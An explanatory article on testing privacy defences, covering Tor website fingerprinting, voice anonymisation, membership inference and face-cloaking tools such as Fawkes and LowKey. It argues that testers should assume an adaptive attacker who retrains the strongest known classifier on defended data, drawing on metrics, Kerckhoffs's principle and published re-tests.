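# How to test privacy defences against attackers that adapt, and why to assume the strongest known classifier

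## What is a learned attacker, and how is a privacy defence tested against one?

A *privacy defence* is a change to data, network traffic or a model, meant to stop an observer from inferring a secret. Encryption hides the content of a web page, but not the number, direction and timing of the packets. Software can disguise a voice but leave the speaker's pacing intact. Observers usually use a machine-learning classifier to look for the secret in these remaining patterns. A *learned attacker* is an attacker who infers the secret with a classifier trained on labelled examples.

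Learned attacks nearly all follow the same procedure. The attacker collects examples for which she knows the answer, such as recordings of traffic to known websites. She trains a classifier to predict the answer from whatever an observer can see. Then she runs the classifier on a victim's data to predict an answer she doesn't know. She doesn't need to break the encryption or understand which details reveal the answer.

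To test a defence, researchers apply it, attack the result themselves and report how often the attack succeeds. Whether a low success rate means that the defence works depends on which attack they ran, what they trained it on and how they measured success.

### Three settings

Most of the evidence comes from three fields. One is *website fingerprinting*, which means inferring which site a person visits from the sizes, timing and direction of encrypted packets. The usual target is Tor, an anonymity network that passes browsing traffic through three volunteer-run relays so that no single relay learns both who the user is and where the traffic is going. The first relay, called the guard, and the user's internet provider both see the user's internet address and a stream of fixed-size packets, which Tor calls cells. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*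 (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents a trace, the recording of one page load, as a list of pairs $(t_i, d_i)$, where $t_i$ is the time of a cell and $d_i$ is its direction, $+1$ for outgoing or $-1$ for incoming.

Suppose someone opens a page about a medical condition. The attacker has loaded that page many times and trained a classifier on the traces, and she now checks whether the victim's trace matches. A defence tries to hide which site the victim visited by changing the trace. It can add dummy cells, delay real ones, or give the traces of many sites a common shape. One much-tested defence, FRONT, scatters dummy cells near the start of the page load and delays nothing. Defences can add traffic and delay, and Cui and colleagues define this *overhead* as the increase divided by the original amount, so a page that grows from 1,000 cells to 1,800 has a bandwidth overhead of 80%.

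Researchers run these tests in two versions. In a *closed world*, the user visits only sites the attacker trained on, and the attacker only has to pick the right one. In an *open world*, the user may visit any site, so the attacker must also recognise when a trace comes from a site she doesn't monitor. Researchers widely regard the open world as the more realistic benchmark, according to *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026).

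*Voice anonymisation* alters recordings to hide the speaker's identity. A call centre might use it to let an outside company analyse its calls without learning who the callers are. Software re-synthesises each utterance in the voice of a "pseudo-speaker" and is meant to preserve the words and the emotion. The attacker has the altered utterance and a few other recordings of the people she is interested in. Her classifier turns every recording into a vector and reports a match when the similarity between two vectors passes a threshold. The main testing ground is the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition that began in 2020. Its organisers also measure *utility*, meaning how useful the data remain, by counting the errors a speech recogniser makes on the altered speech and checking how well software can still tell sadness from anger.

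In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model trained on a hospital's health records, where learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals that the person was a patient there. The attacker submits the record and sees the model's output, typically a list of probabilities. The secret is a single bit, in or out, and it leaks because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones.

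Here the attacker starts without labelled examples of members and non-members, so she has to make them. She trains *shadow models* to imitate the target, using data she chose, and records how they respond to examples inside and outside their training sets. These responses are her labelled data. A defence can change either the model's training or its output. MemGuard, for example, adds noise to the output probabilities to confuse the attacker's classifier, but never enough to change the model's top answer.

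### Keeping score

The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of cases the attacker gets right, which should be compared with chance. *Local Order Matters* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small neural network in a closed world of 95 sites, where blind guessing succeeds about 1.05% of the time. The network identified 94.1% of undefended traces and 54.2% of traces defended by FRONT. The defence cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points, but the attacker still did about fifty times better than guessing. In membership inference, where testers usually present equal numbers of members and non-members, chance is 50%, so an accuracy of 54.2% would be only slightly better than guessing.

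Accuracy is misleading when the visits an attacker looks for are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 page visits go to sites she monitors. Her classifier catches 90 of those 100 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. Its accuracy is about 95%, while a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99%. Of the 585 visits her classifier flags, only 90, or about 15%, are to monitored sites.

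Open-world tests therefore report two numbers. *Recall*, also known as the *true positive rate*, is the share of real cases that the attacker catches (90% in the example). *Precision* is the share of her accusations that are correct (15%). Precision depends on how rare the target is, even if the classifier stays the same. In *Beyond a Single Perspective (2025)*, the most precise attack tested reaches 50.3% precision when unmonitored visits are as common as monitored ones, and 36.3% when they are five times as common.

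A precision figure is nearly impossible to interpret without its base rate. Shadbeh and colleagues mixed traces of their own page loads with real Tor users' traffic at a guard relay. Their best attack reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 when about 9% of visits went to monitored pages. These figures imply roughly four false alarms per 1,000 unmonitored visits, assuming every false alarm came from an unmonitored visit. At the same error rates, precision would fall to about 18% if only one visit in 1,000 went to a monitored page.

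Voice researchers measure an attacker's success with the *equal error rate*, or EER. Raising the similarity threshold for declaring a match makes the attacker miss more true matches but accept fewer false ones. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where these two kinds of error are equally frequent. A lower EER means a more accurate attacker. At 0% she separates speakers perfectly, and at 50% she is guessing, which is ideal privacy. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, report an EER of 4.6% on unprotected speech and 49.5% for the most private system in their 2024 competition. That system transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read the transcript, which removes most of the emotion.

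The EER describes the attacker's performance at one threshold, which may not be the one she would choose. With an EER of 20%, she would wrongly match about 200 out of 1,000 strangers. An attacker searching a crowd for one voice would set the threshold far higher and accept that she will usually miss her target. The EER does not show how well she would do at that higher threshold.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes this kind of objection to average scores in general, using two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and flips a coin for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but A ruins the privacy of a few people while B is practically useless.

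They then found a real attack with this failing. It guesses that a record was in the training data when the model's error on that record is small, and its accuracy is 60%. Yet only 48% of the guesses were right among the 1% of records with the smallest errors. The attack's accuracy came from identifying non-members, which it did without a mistake among the 1% of records with the largest errors.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the *true positive rate at a low false positive rate* instead, which is the share of real members the attacker identifies while wrongly accusing almost no non-members. With wrong accusations held to 0.1% of non-members, the 60% attack identifies 0% of members. Unlike precision, this measure does not depend on how common members are, which an outsider rarely knows. *LeakBoost (2026)*, an attack paper, treats it as the convention of the field. But it still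 averages over a whole population, so it can greatly understate the risk to the most exposed records.

### Static and adaptive attackers

A good measure does not help if the attack is weak. Attacks are most often weak because they were built for undefended data and then run unchanged on defended data, meaning the data, traffic or model outputs after the defence is applied. An attacker that uses such an attack is called a *static attacker*.

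*A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how a test can go wrong. In it, a defence cuts every face image into blocks and rearranges them in the same order each time. A face recogniser trained only on normal faces will probably fail completely, so the defence will get an excellent score. But the image still contains all the original information, and anyone who knows how the blocks were rearranged can put them back.

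An *adaptive attacker* knows how the defence works and changes the attack in response, by retraining the classifier on defended data, redesigning the attack, or both. If the defence rearranges images of faces, for example, the attacker could reverse the shuffle or train a new recogniser on shuffled images. VoicePrivacy researchers also distinguish levels of partial knowledge about the defence.

Even when attackers are retrained on defended traffic, the choice of classifier can greatly change the result. Xu and colleagues trained four classifiers on the same FRONT-defended traffic, and their accuracies were 25.0%, 30.7%, 38.5% and 54.2%. On undefended traffic, the same four had all scored between 88.8% and 94.1%, which would have given a tester little reason to prefer one. The three weaker classifiers were simplified versions of older published attacks, so the size of the gap doesn't show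 how well the originals would perform. The most accurate was a scaled-down relative of Deep Fingerprinting, a well-known neural-network attack. None of the four could use timing, so an attacker that can might exceed 54.2%.

The *strongest known classifier* is the published attack that succeeds most often when each attack is properly trained and tuned on the defended data. The word "known" allows for the possibility that a later attack may be better. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) similarly measure a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves against it.

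### The cycle of defence and attack

Veicht, Renggli and Barradas (2023), who present *DeepSE-WF*, a tool for estimating how much a fingerprinting defence leaks, describe the history of their field as a repeating cycle. Researchers design a defence and find that existing attacks have low accuracy against it. Later, someone designs a new attack that achieves high accuracy, and work begins on the next defence.

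Membership inference has been round this loop too. The designers of MemGuard, and of a defence called adversarial regularisation (which trains the model against a simulated attacker), reported attack accuracies within two points of a coin flip. Song and Mittal attacked the same defences again:

| Defence | Dataset | Attack accuracy first reported | Attack accuracy on re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | Purchase100 | 51.6% | 59.5% |
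| Adversarial regularisation | Texas100 | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| MemGuard | Location30 | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| MemGuard | Texas100 | 50.3% | 74.2% |

Song and Mittal's new attacks mostly computed a simple quantity from the model's output, such as its confidence in the correct label, and compared it with a threshold. The original evaluations had relied on neural-network attackers, which can underperform when their settings are poor. A later attack can therefore outperform earlier ones without any advance in machine learning, because somebody tried something the first testers had not.

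In the 2024 voice anonymisation competition, four systems scored an EER of at least 40% against the standard attacker, which was retrained on each system's output. The organisers then invited other teams to attack those four and three of the baseline systems. The best attacks cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the four leading systems dropped from the 40% category to the 20% category. The best defences still kept the EER above 25%, which is moderate protection but well below their original scores.

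For 2026, the organisers replaced the standard attacker with a model that trains first on about 9,000 hours of artificially converted voices and then on the output of the system under test. In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues call it the strongest threat model considered to date. Against it, the best of the old baseline defences has an EER of 21.3%, down from about 34% in the 2024 test. The new attacker doesn't account for all of that drop, because the new test also compares men's voices with women's. *LiveAnon (2026)*, which describes a system for anonymising live speech, lists its 2024-style and 2026-style scores separately because the newer attacker is stronger.

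Defences against website fingerprinting have the same weakness. The first limitation of existing defences that Cui and colleagues list is vulnerability to attackers who train on defended traffic.

In all these cases, a low score alone is not evidence of privacy, because it has two possible causes. The defence may have removed the information, or the classifier may have failed to find information that is still there. Either could produce an attack accuracy of 50.1%. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that some of the high error rates in their 2024 results came from attackers that generalised poorly.

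## Why assume that the attacker knows the defence and moves last?

A tester who wants to rule out a weak attack has to decide what the attacker knows and when she chooses her classifier. Security researchers usually assume the worst case, in which she knows how the defence works and picks her attack after the defender has committed to the defence.

### Secrecy of the method

The assumption that the attacker knows the defence comes from cryptography. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the English translation reprinted in Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. The system here means the tables, code books and machines. The key stays secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it.

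Kerckhoffs had a practical reason. A few people exchanging letters for a short time can keep a method secret, but an army uses one system indefinitely and gives it to many people, so any battle could expose it. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy. Cryptographers now use the name *Kerckhoffs's principle* for the rule that security should depend on the key alone.

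Privacy defences usually can't be kept secret, because an attacker can get any software that is available to ordinary people. Even without reading the code, she can run her own web pages, recordings or photos through it and keep the results, which gives her labelled examples of defended data.

A defence can hide only its random choices, such as where FRONT puts the dummy cells in a particular page load. These choices work like a key, so in a fair test the attacker knows the rule that generates them but not the values drawn for the victim. The fixed shuffle of face images that Hanisch and colleagues describe has no such key.

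### The order of moves

The second assumption, that the attacker moves last, holds because the defender has to change the data before the attacker sees them. The attacker can then study the changed data and choose a classifier to suit them.

Let $A(h, D)$ be the success of classifier $h$ against defence $D$, and let $h_0$ be a classifier built for undefended data. Then

$$A(h_0, D) \le \max_h A(h, D).$$

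A static test measures the left-hand side, but the user's privacy depends on the right-hand side. The inequality holds for any $h_0$ because $h_0$ is one of the classifiers on the right. So every attack that a tester runs gives only a lower bound on how much the defence leaks, and the most successful of her attacks gives the tightest one. An upper bound would take a mathematical argument covering every possible classifier.

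Apart from sampling error, the bound holds under the conditions of the test. A real attacker with worse training data than the tester's may do less well.

Static tests become more misleading when designers tune a defence against the test attacker. A designer who tries many defences and keeps the one with the best score is minimising $A(h_0, D)$, and

$$\min_D A(h_0, D) \;\le\; \max_h \min_D A(h, D) \;\le\; \min_D \max_h A(h, D).$$

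The left-hand side is the score a designer can reach when the attacker can't change her classifier. The middle is the score when the attacker picks the best classifier she can, but has to pick before the designer does. The right-hand side is the best score any defence can reach once the attacker can respond to it. The gap between these scores may partly explain why MemGuard did so much worse when Song and Mittal re-tested it.

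Suppose, for example, that page A sends 10 packets, page B sends 20, and the victim is equally likely to visit either. The old classifier guesses B whenever it counts more than 15 packets. One defence adds 10 dummy packets to every visit, and another pads both pages to 20 packets.

| Defence | Packets, page A | Packets, page B | Old classifier (splits at 15) | Best packet-counting classifier | Dummies for one visit to each page |
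|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Add 10 dummies to every visit | 20 | 30 | 50% | 100% (splits at 25) | 20 |
| Pad both pages to 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% | 10 |

The old classifier guesses B every time against either defence, so both defences hold it to 50% accuracy, the best possible result. But the first defence hides nothing from an attacker who moves her threshold to 25, and it uses twice as many dummy packets. Padding both pages to 20 works against every attacker who only counts packets, however much data or computing power she has, because both pages then have the same count. An attacker who also looked at timing might still tell them apart.

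### Attacks on recorded data

The attacker's last move may come years after the defender's. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a military cipher needed to stay secure for only three or four hours, since orders soon lose their importance. Kerckhoffs replied that secrets often matter for longer than a day, and gave the example of a besieged commander writing to the army coming to relieve the city.

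A privacy defence may have to withstand attacks invented later if the observer can keep the data and the secret stays sensitive. An internet provider could store Tor traces, along with labelled examples from the same weeks, and run a better classifier on them when somebody invents one. A published voice recording or a downloadable model also remains open to later attacks. A company that runs its model on its own servers can improve the defence for future queries, but it can't change the outputs an attacker has already saved.

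In the notation above, $D$ is fixed for recorded data while the set of known classifiers grows, so the success of the strongest known classifier can rise over time but can't fall.

### Fawkes and LowKey

Photo cloaking is a well-documented example. In 2020 a team at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that makes small changes to people's photos before they post them. The changes are meant to prevent companies that collect photos online from building face recognition systems that can identify those people. The user is the defender and the company is the attacker.

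A face recogniser passes each photo through a *feature extractor*, a neural network $\Phi$ that turns the photo into a vector, so that photos of the same person end up close together. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe how the program takes the user's photo $x$ and a photo $x_T$ of someone who looks very different, and searches for a change $\delta$ (the "cloak") that solves

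$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\, \Phi(x \oplus \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta| < \rho.$$

The limit $\rho$ keeps the change too small for people to notice. If a company collects the cloaked photos, it stores the wrong vectors under the user's name. When a street camera later takes a normal photo of her, that photo's vector is far from the stored ones, and the system identifies her as someone else. The user doesn't know which extractor the company has, so Fawkes computes the cloak on an extractor it has and relies on the cloak also working against others.

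Shan and colleagues reported that cloaking prevented recognition at least 95% of the time regardless of how the company trained its model, and 100% of the time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They also reported that the cloaks withstood a range of countermeasures, but warned that a company with many uncloaked photos of a user could defeat the protection. A second tool, LowKey, appeared as a web application in January 2021. Cherepanova and colleagues (2021) reported that it cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1%.

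Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools on photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity cloaked all of their photos in the company's collection, and the system then tried to identify them from uncloaked photos. The results were averaged over 20 celebrities. The cloaks worked against WebFace, an ordinary extractor, which misidentified cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

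They then tried an attacker who knows nothing about cloaking and waits for better models. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against WebFace, the extractor used to compute its cloaks. An update in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its new target, Celeb1M, and also worked against three other established extractors. But it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier, and against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had adapted to faces.

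LowKey held up against MagFace but did much worse against the adapted CLIP model, which misidentified LowKey users about 16% of the time. The model's usual error rate was about 8%, so LowKey still gave some protection, but not much. The researchers knew of no working face recognition system based on CLIP, so this result shows what a company could have built at the time.

They found a similar pattern in ordinary image recognition. They altered images to defeat four networks that were state of the art in 2015, then tested later networks on them. The altered images cut accuracy from 76% to 8% for a December 2015 network, but only from 83% to 57% for the newest one, from October 2020. The alterations became less effective over time, but not at a predictable rate, and one 2019 network's accuracy fell to 26%.

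A company that doesn't want to wait can train on cloaked photos. The researchers ran photos of 265 of the celebrities through the public tools and trained WebFace to recognise each person in both the cloaked and the normal versions. After only 500 training steps, WebFace identified other cloaked users as reliably as it identified everyone else. The researchers also trained a detector on photos of 25 people, and it picked out cloaked photos of 20 other people with 99.8% precision and recall. A company could use such a detector to discard cloaked photos and keep any normal ones.

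The company can also use a cloak-resistant model without getting worse results on normal photos. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used MagFace first and turned to a cloak-resistant model only when MagFace was unsure, accuracy on normal photos was at least as good as with MagFace alone.

### Why a patch cannot help

Installing a software update closes a security hole from then on, but switching to a better cloak can't protect photos that a company has already collected. Once the company has a model that resists the old cloak, it can build its system from those photos and ignore everything the user posts afterwards. Faces change slowly enough for a system trained on photos of a 20-year-old to recognise the same person at 30.

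Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested what happens to a user who upgrades. They cloaked half of a person's photos with the original Fawkes and half with the update. Celeb1M had failed every time when all the photos carried the new cloak, but with the mix its error rate was 6%. People had downloaded Fawkes about 500,000 times by April 2021, so many users may have had photos with both cloaks.

The researchers conclude that there can be no arms race. A cloak has to work against every future model, because the company needs only one model that resists an old cloak. Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that correspondents can change the key. Users can't change the cloak on a photo that is already in someone else's database. Many people also had photos online before cloaking existed, and even one uncloaked photo can greatly reduce the protection.

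### The tool makers' replies

Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photos from the web, raised some of these objections in 2020. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that cloaking had come too late and that Clearview could use Fawkes to improve its own model. In the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's designers, replied that such training "does not work against a poisoning attack", because Clearview would not know which photos were cloaked. The later experiment avoided this problem because the researchers cloaked the training photos themselves and so knew which ones were cloaked.

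Zhao also expected users' cloaked photos to eventually outnumber their older, uncloaked ones. That protects users less than it seems to, because a system that looks for the closest match may need only one good uncloaked photo to identify someone.

In early 2021, the cloaks stopped working against Microsoft's service. Emily Wenger, who co-led the project, told reporters that the service "suddenly somehow became robust", according to NDTV. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* reports that the team updated Fawkes after seeing evidence that Microsoft's system had been trained against it. An article from the University of Chicago called the contest a "cat-and-mouse arms race". The update could help with photos that users had not yet posted.

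A more modest argument for cloaking is that it makes mass surveillance harder and more expensive. In *SoK*, a survey of such tools, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) explain that the tools are meant for systems that scan everyone. They concede that the tools will probably fail against an operator who makes a special effort to identify one person. But a company would need to do the training in the 2021 experiment only once, and could then recognise all users of the two tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry that some people will trust the cloak and post photos they would otherwise have kept offline.

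### Newer cloaks

*Ulixes* (Cilloni, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites the failure of Fawkes and LowKey as a reason to try a different kind of defence. Its cloak is meant to stop a system from identifying the user in the cloaked photo itself, even if the company already has normal photos of them. This kind of defence can let the user move last. For example, someone who walks past a camera in patterned glasses can choose the pattern after the operator has installed the model. But a cloaked photo that stays online loses this advantage, because the company can try again with a later model.

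Several later papers test "adaptive" attackers who do little more than filter the image. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) uses smoothing filters. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (2024), by Chow, Hu and colleagues, tests their tool, Chameleon, against filters and image compression. They also argue that an attacker can't undo a user's mask because reproducing it would take the user's own photos and the same random choices, which is closer to having a secret key. But an attacker who trains a recogniser to cope with masks in general doesn't need to reproduce any particular one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues thought that secret randomness for each user might block this kind of training, but they called how to design such a cloak an open problem and noted that it would still be vulnerable to an attacker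 who waits.

Another, simpler weakness of Chameleon is that its masks make a user's photos resemble one another, so someone who searches with one masked photo can find the rest. In *Protego*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed a cloak to prevent this. In their test, an average of 72% of the top matches showed the right person when no photos were cloaked, compared with 18% when Protego was used on both the search photo and the stored photos. When they removed the part of the method that makes cloaked photos differ from one another, the figure rose to 79%, worse than with no cloak.

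Wang and colleagues accept that training on cloaked photos might weaken Protego. They consider it impractical for a large search engine because people would have to label the photos by hand, but the 2021 experiment suggests that hand-labelling is unnecessary. An attacker can take a public collection of celebrity photos that already have names attached and cloak them herself with Protego's public code. Protego's designers tested it on such a collection.

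The choice of recogniser is also still a problem. *AuraMask* (2026), which presents cloaks that look like attractive photo filters, compares them with Fawkes and LowKey on pretrained models that include ArcFace, VGGFace2 and Facenet. These models come from the same software library as three of the older extractors that the updated Fawkes still worked against in 2021.

Some cloaks lose much of their effect even when the attacker doesn't adapt. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how the designers of 13 methods had tested them. Many had given the recogniser the whole photo, whereas a working system first finds the face, straightens it and crops the image. With these steps added, the success rate of a standard cloaking method fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of their own method fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. Against three modern recognisers that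 neither method had used to compute its cloaks, the standard method lost 90% to 98% of its protection and theirs lost 20% to 69%. Accounting for the straightening and cropping when computing the cloak recovered much of the loss. But none of the recognisers had been specially trained on cloaked photos, so these results measure protection only against an attacker that doesn't adapt.

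## What happens when the attacker is retrained on defended data?

The simplest way for an attacker to adapt is to keep the design of her classifier and train it again on defended data. She only needs to be able to run the defence. A tester can play this attacker in four steps:

1. Split the labelled data into a training part and a test part. If the attacker will have to recognise people she didn't train on, as in most voice tests, no one should appear in both parts.
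2. Apply the defence to both parts, drawing its random choices separately for each, because the attacker doesn't know the ones made for the victim.
3. Train a new classifier on the defended training part, and tune its settings on defended data too.
4. Run it on the defended test part and report how often it succeeds.

The tester has to split the recordings into training and test sets before applying the defence. A defence that makes random choices can turn one recording into many slightly different versions, and if versions of the same recording ended up in both sets, the classifier could match them to each other.

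Without retraining, a classifier can fail for a reason that has nothing to do with privacy. Let $X$ be what an observer would see without the defence, and $D(X)$ what she sees with it. A classifier trained on undefended data learns to approximate

$$h_0(z) = \arg\max_s P(s \mid X = z),$$

the most probable secret $s$ when an undefended observation looks like $z$. The attacker needs

$$h^*(z) = \arg\max_s P(s \mid D(X) = z).$$

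If the defence produces observations unlike anything in undefended data, $h_0$ has not learned from similar examples and its answers are close to arbitrary. This happens even if the defence is perfectly reversible, like the fixed shuffle of face images. The failure shows only that the defended data look different from the training data.

Retraining also helps software that the defence isn't meant to fool. In *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*, Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran an ordinary speech recogniser on anonymised speech, and it got more words wrong than on the original recordings. When they retrained the recogniser on anonymised speech, it made fewer errors, in some cases almost as few as on the originals. The anonymised speech therefore still contained enough information to identify many of the words the recogniser had first got wrong.

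### Parrot recognition

Retraining against a privacy defence goes back at least to early work on hiding faces. In *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (2003, followed by a journal article with the same title in 2005), Newton, Sweeney and Malin wanted surveillance camera owners to be able to share video without face recognition software tracking the people in it. They tried covering the eyes and nose, averaging blocks of pixels, and turning every pixel black or white, but none of these was effective.

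According to Hanisch and colleagues, Newton's team was the first to propose retraining a face recogniser on altered photos. The team called an attacker who trains on normal photos "naive" and one who trains on altered photos a "parrot". The parrot applies the defender's alteration to her own gallery of known faces, then compares altered photos with altered photos. A black bar over the eyes no longer causes a mismatch, because every photo has one. The parrot did much better than the naive attacker.

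Newton and her colleagues proposed a defence called k-Same, which averages $k$ similar faces and replaces each with the average. If the collection has one photo per person, $k$ people share an identical image, so any guess about who is in it can be right for only one of them. This limits recognition to $1/k$ (Gross, Sweeney and colleagues, 2006, *Model-Based Face De-Identification*). The limit also holds for parrots, which are recognisers retrained on defended images, because it follows from the images themselves and not from a test of any recogniser.

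Most later designers of biometric defences did not test them against attackers retrained on defended data. Hanisch and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found that most papers had borrowed their tests from research on recognition, including recognisers trained only on unaltered data. They then tested ten ways of altering faces against both kinds of attacker, using photos of 1,000 celebrities. The retrained attacker did better against eight of the ten.

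The results depended heavily on how much of the recogniser the researchers retrained. Modern face recognisers learn in two stages. First, a feature extractor learns from a large background collection what distinguishes faces in general. Then the system learns the particular people it has to identify. When the researchers used altered photos only in the second stage, accuracy stayed below 30% for every alteration except Fawkes. When they also retrained one extractor on altered photos of 9,000 other people, the system identified more than 60% of both blurred faces and faces with randomly deleted pixels, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

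The contrast was even sharper for gait. The data were recordings of 57 people walking, each stored as the movement of 52 points on the body. The naive attacker did no better than chance against any of the gait defences, so a static test would have given all of them a perfect score. Retraining the attacker defeated several of them, including one that kept only the movement of the legs.

Retraining did not always help the attacker. Against k-Same, the parrot and naive attackers did about equally well, as expected if little information is left, although the researchers had to adapt the method in a way that loses its guarantee. CIAGAN, which replaces each face with a synthetic one, did better against the parrot attacker than against the naive one. The researchers suspect that the replaced faces made it hard for the extractor to learn anything useful. Against two defences that add moderate noise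 to gait data, the attacker did best when only 25% of its training data was defended. The classifier seems to need some clean examples to learn what distinguishes people, and some noisy ones to learn to cope with the noise. A tester should therefore try several mixtures before concluding that a noisy defence works.

Hanisch and colleagues also criticise tests for including too many people. A crowd of 1,000 makes recognition hard, which suits a test of recognition software. But it also makes anonymisation easy, because almost everyone has a lookalike. A real attacker may be able to rule out many candidates using a device identifier or the person's age. When the researchers reduced the number of candidates, recognition accuracy against most defences rose by more than the better odds of guessing could explain.

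### What a voice attacker knows

Voice researchers have studied retraining most systematically. In their tests the attacker can anonymise her reference recordings of the people she is looking for, and she can also anonymise the data on which she trains her classifier. This gives four standard attackers:

| Attacker | Reference recordings | Training data | Knows which new voice the victim was given |
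|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original | Original | No |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised | Original | No |
| Semi-informed | Anonymised | Anonymised | No |
| Informed | Anonymised | Anonymised | Yes |

The semi-informed attacker, who knows the method but not the random choices, is the one to assume under Kerckhoffs's principle. The informed attacker also knows those choices. This is rarely realistic, but testing against her helps show whether the defence removed the speaker's identity or only disguised it.

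Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-Based Privacy Protection Against Informed Attackers*, wrote that all earlier studies had assumed an attacker who didn't know about the anonymisation. They tested software that converts a speaker's voice into a target speaker's voice. One method stretches and compresses the frequencies of the speech, and another uses a neural network to separate the voice from the words. The software could use one target voice for everybody, assign each speaker a permanent one, or pick a new one for every utterance. On unprotected speech, their main classifier had an EER of 4.3%. These are its EERs on converted speech, where 50% would be ideal privacy:

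| Method | Target voice | Ignorant | Semi-informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency warping | Same for everybody | 24.3% | 12.8% | 4.7% |
| Frequency warping | One per speaker | 31.0% | 23.4% | 3.9% |
| Frequency warping | New for each utterance | 27.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Neural network | Same for everybody | 27.7% | 13.6% | 4.7% |
| Neural network | One per speaker | 32.2% | 43.0% | 0.2% |
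| Neural network | New for each utterance | 30.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |

None of the methods gave much protection against the informed attacker, because the converted speech still contained the speaker's identity. Picking a new voice for every utterance gave almost no protection against the semi-informed attacker either, although it seems like the most careful option. With an older type of classifier, the ignorant attacker's EER against the neural network version of this defence was 49.9%, which looks like near-perfect privacy, but retraining the same classifier cut it to 10.5%.

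The 43.0% is odd because an attacker who knew more did worse. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's references having different target voices from the victim's recordings. Her training data probably made things worse. Each training speaker had one permanent target voice, so her classifier could tell speakers apart by recognising the target, which is misleading when the victim's target is different.

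The true figure for this defence can't be higher than 32.2%, because a semi-informed attacker can also run the ignorant attack. She could probably do better by giving her training speakers a new voice for each utterance, so that her classifier has to ignore the target voice. The organisers of the VoicePrivacy Challenge later moved away from training data with one voice per speaker, according to *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022).

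The informed attacker's 0.2% is far below the 4.3% for unprotected speech, so the defence made speakers easier to tell apart. When each speaker has a permanent target voice, an attacker who knows which voice belongs to whom can use it to identify the speaker.

### The first VoicePrivacy Challenge

The 2020 challenge used the ignorant and lazy-informed attackers for its official scores. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020), which announced the competition, already mentions that the EER falls when attackers retrain on anonymised data. The organisers left that test until after the competition and asked for volunteers to supply the data.

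Teams submitted 16 systems, and the organisers added two baselines. Unprotected speech had an EER of 3.29%. The ignorant attacker's EER ranged from 22.56% to 53.37%, and six systems scored above 50%, which fully met the competition's goal. Human listeners also thought the anonymised voices sounded much less like the original speakers.

Anonymising the reference recordings lowered the EER for every system, even with the old classifier, and the highest was now 37.79%. K2 fell to 3.75%, from above 50% against the ignorant attacker, which had been the third-best result. Its output sounded very different from the original recordings, so a classifier comparing the two did poorly. But K2 took its new voices from the small group of test speakers, and the anonymised voices were still easy to tell apart from one another.

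The change also altered which systems looked best. Five systems beat the main baseline against the ignorant attacker and four beat it against the lazy-informed one, but no system did both, so a buyer who picked the best system on the weaker test would have chosen one that did not beat the baseline on the stronger test.

Four teams supplied anonymised training data, so the organisers could retrain the classifier for those teams' systems and for the two baselines. The EER dropped substantially for all six systems, leaving them closer to unprotected speech, though still better than no protection. Tomashenko and colleagues concluded that testing with a classifier trained on original speech gives a false impression of protection. From 2022, the challenge used only the semi-informed attacker to score privacy.

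### When the retrained attacker is weak

Retraining removes one cause of a misleadingly low attack score, but the new classifier may still be poor. The standard attacker in the 2024 challenge was trained on about 360 hours of anonymised speech from 921 people, with the same network design and settings for every defence, and then tested on different speakers. A classifier can do well on its training speakers by relying on details that don't help it recognise anyone else. Its EER on new speakers will then be high even if the defended speech still reveals who is speaking.

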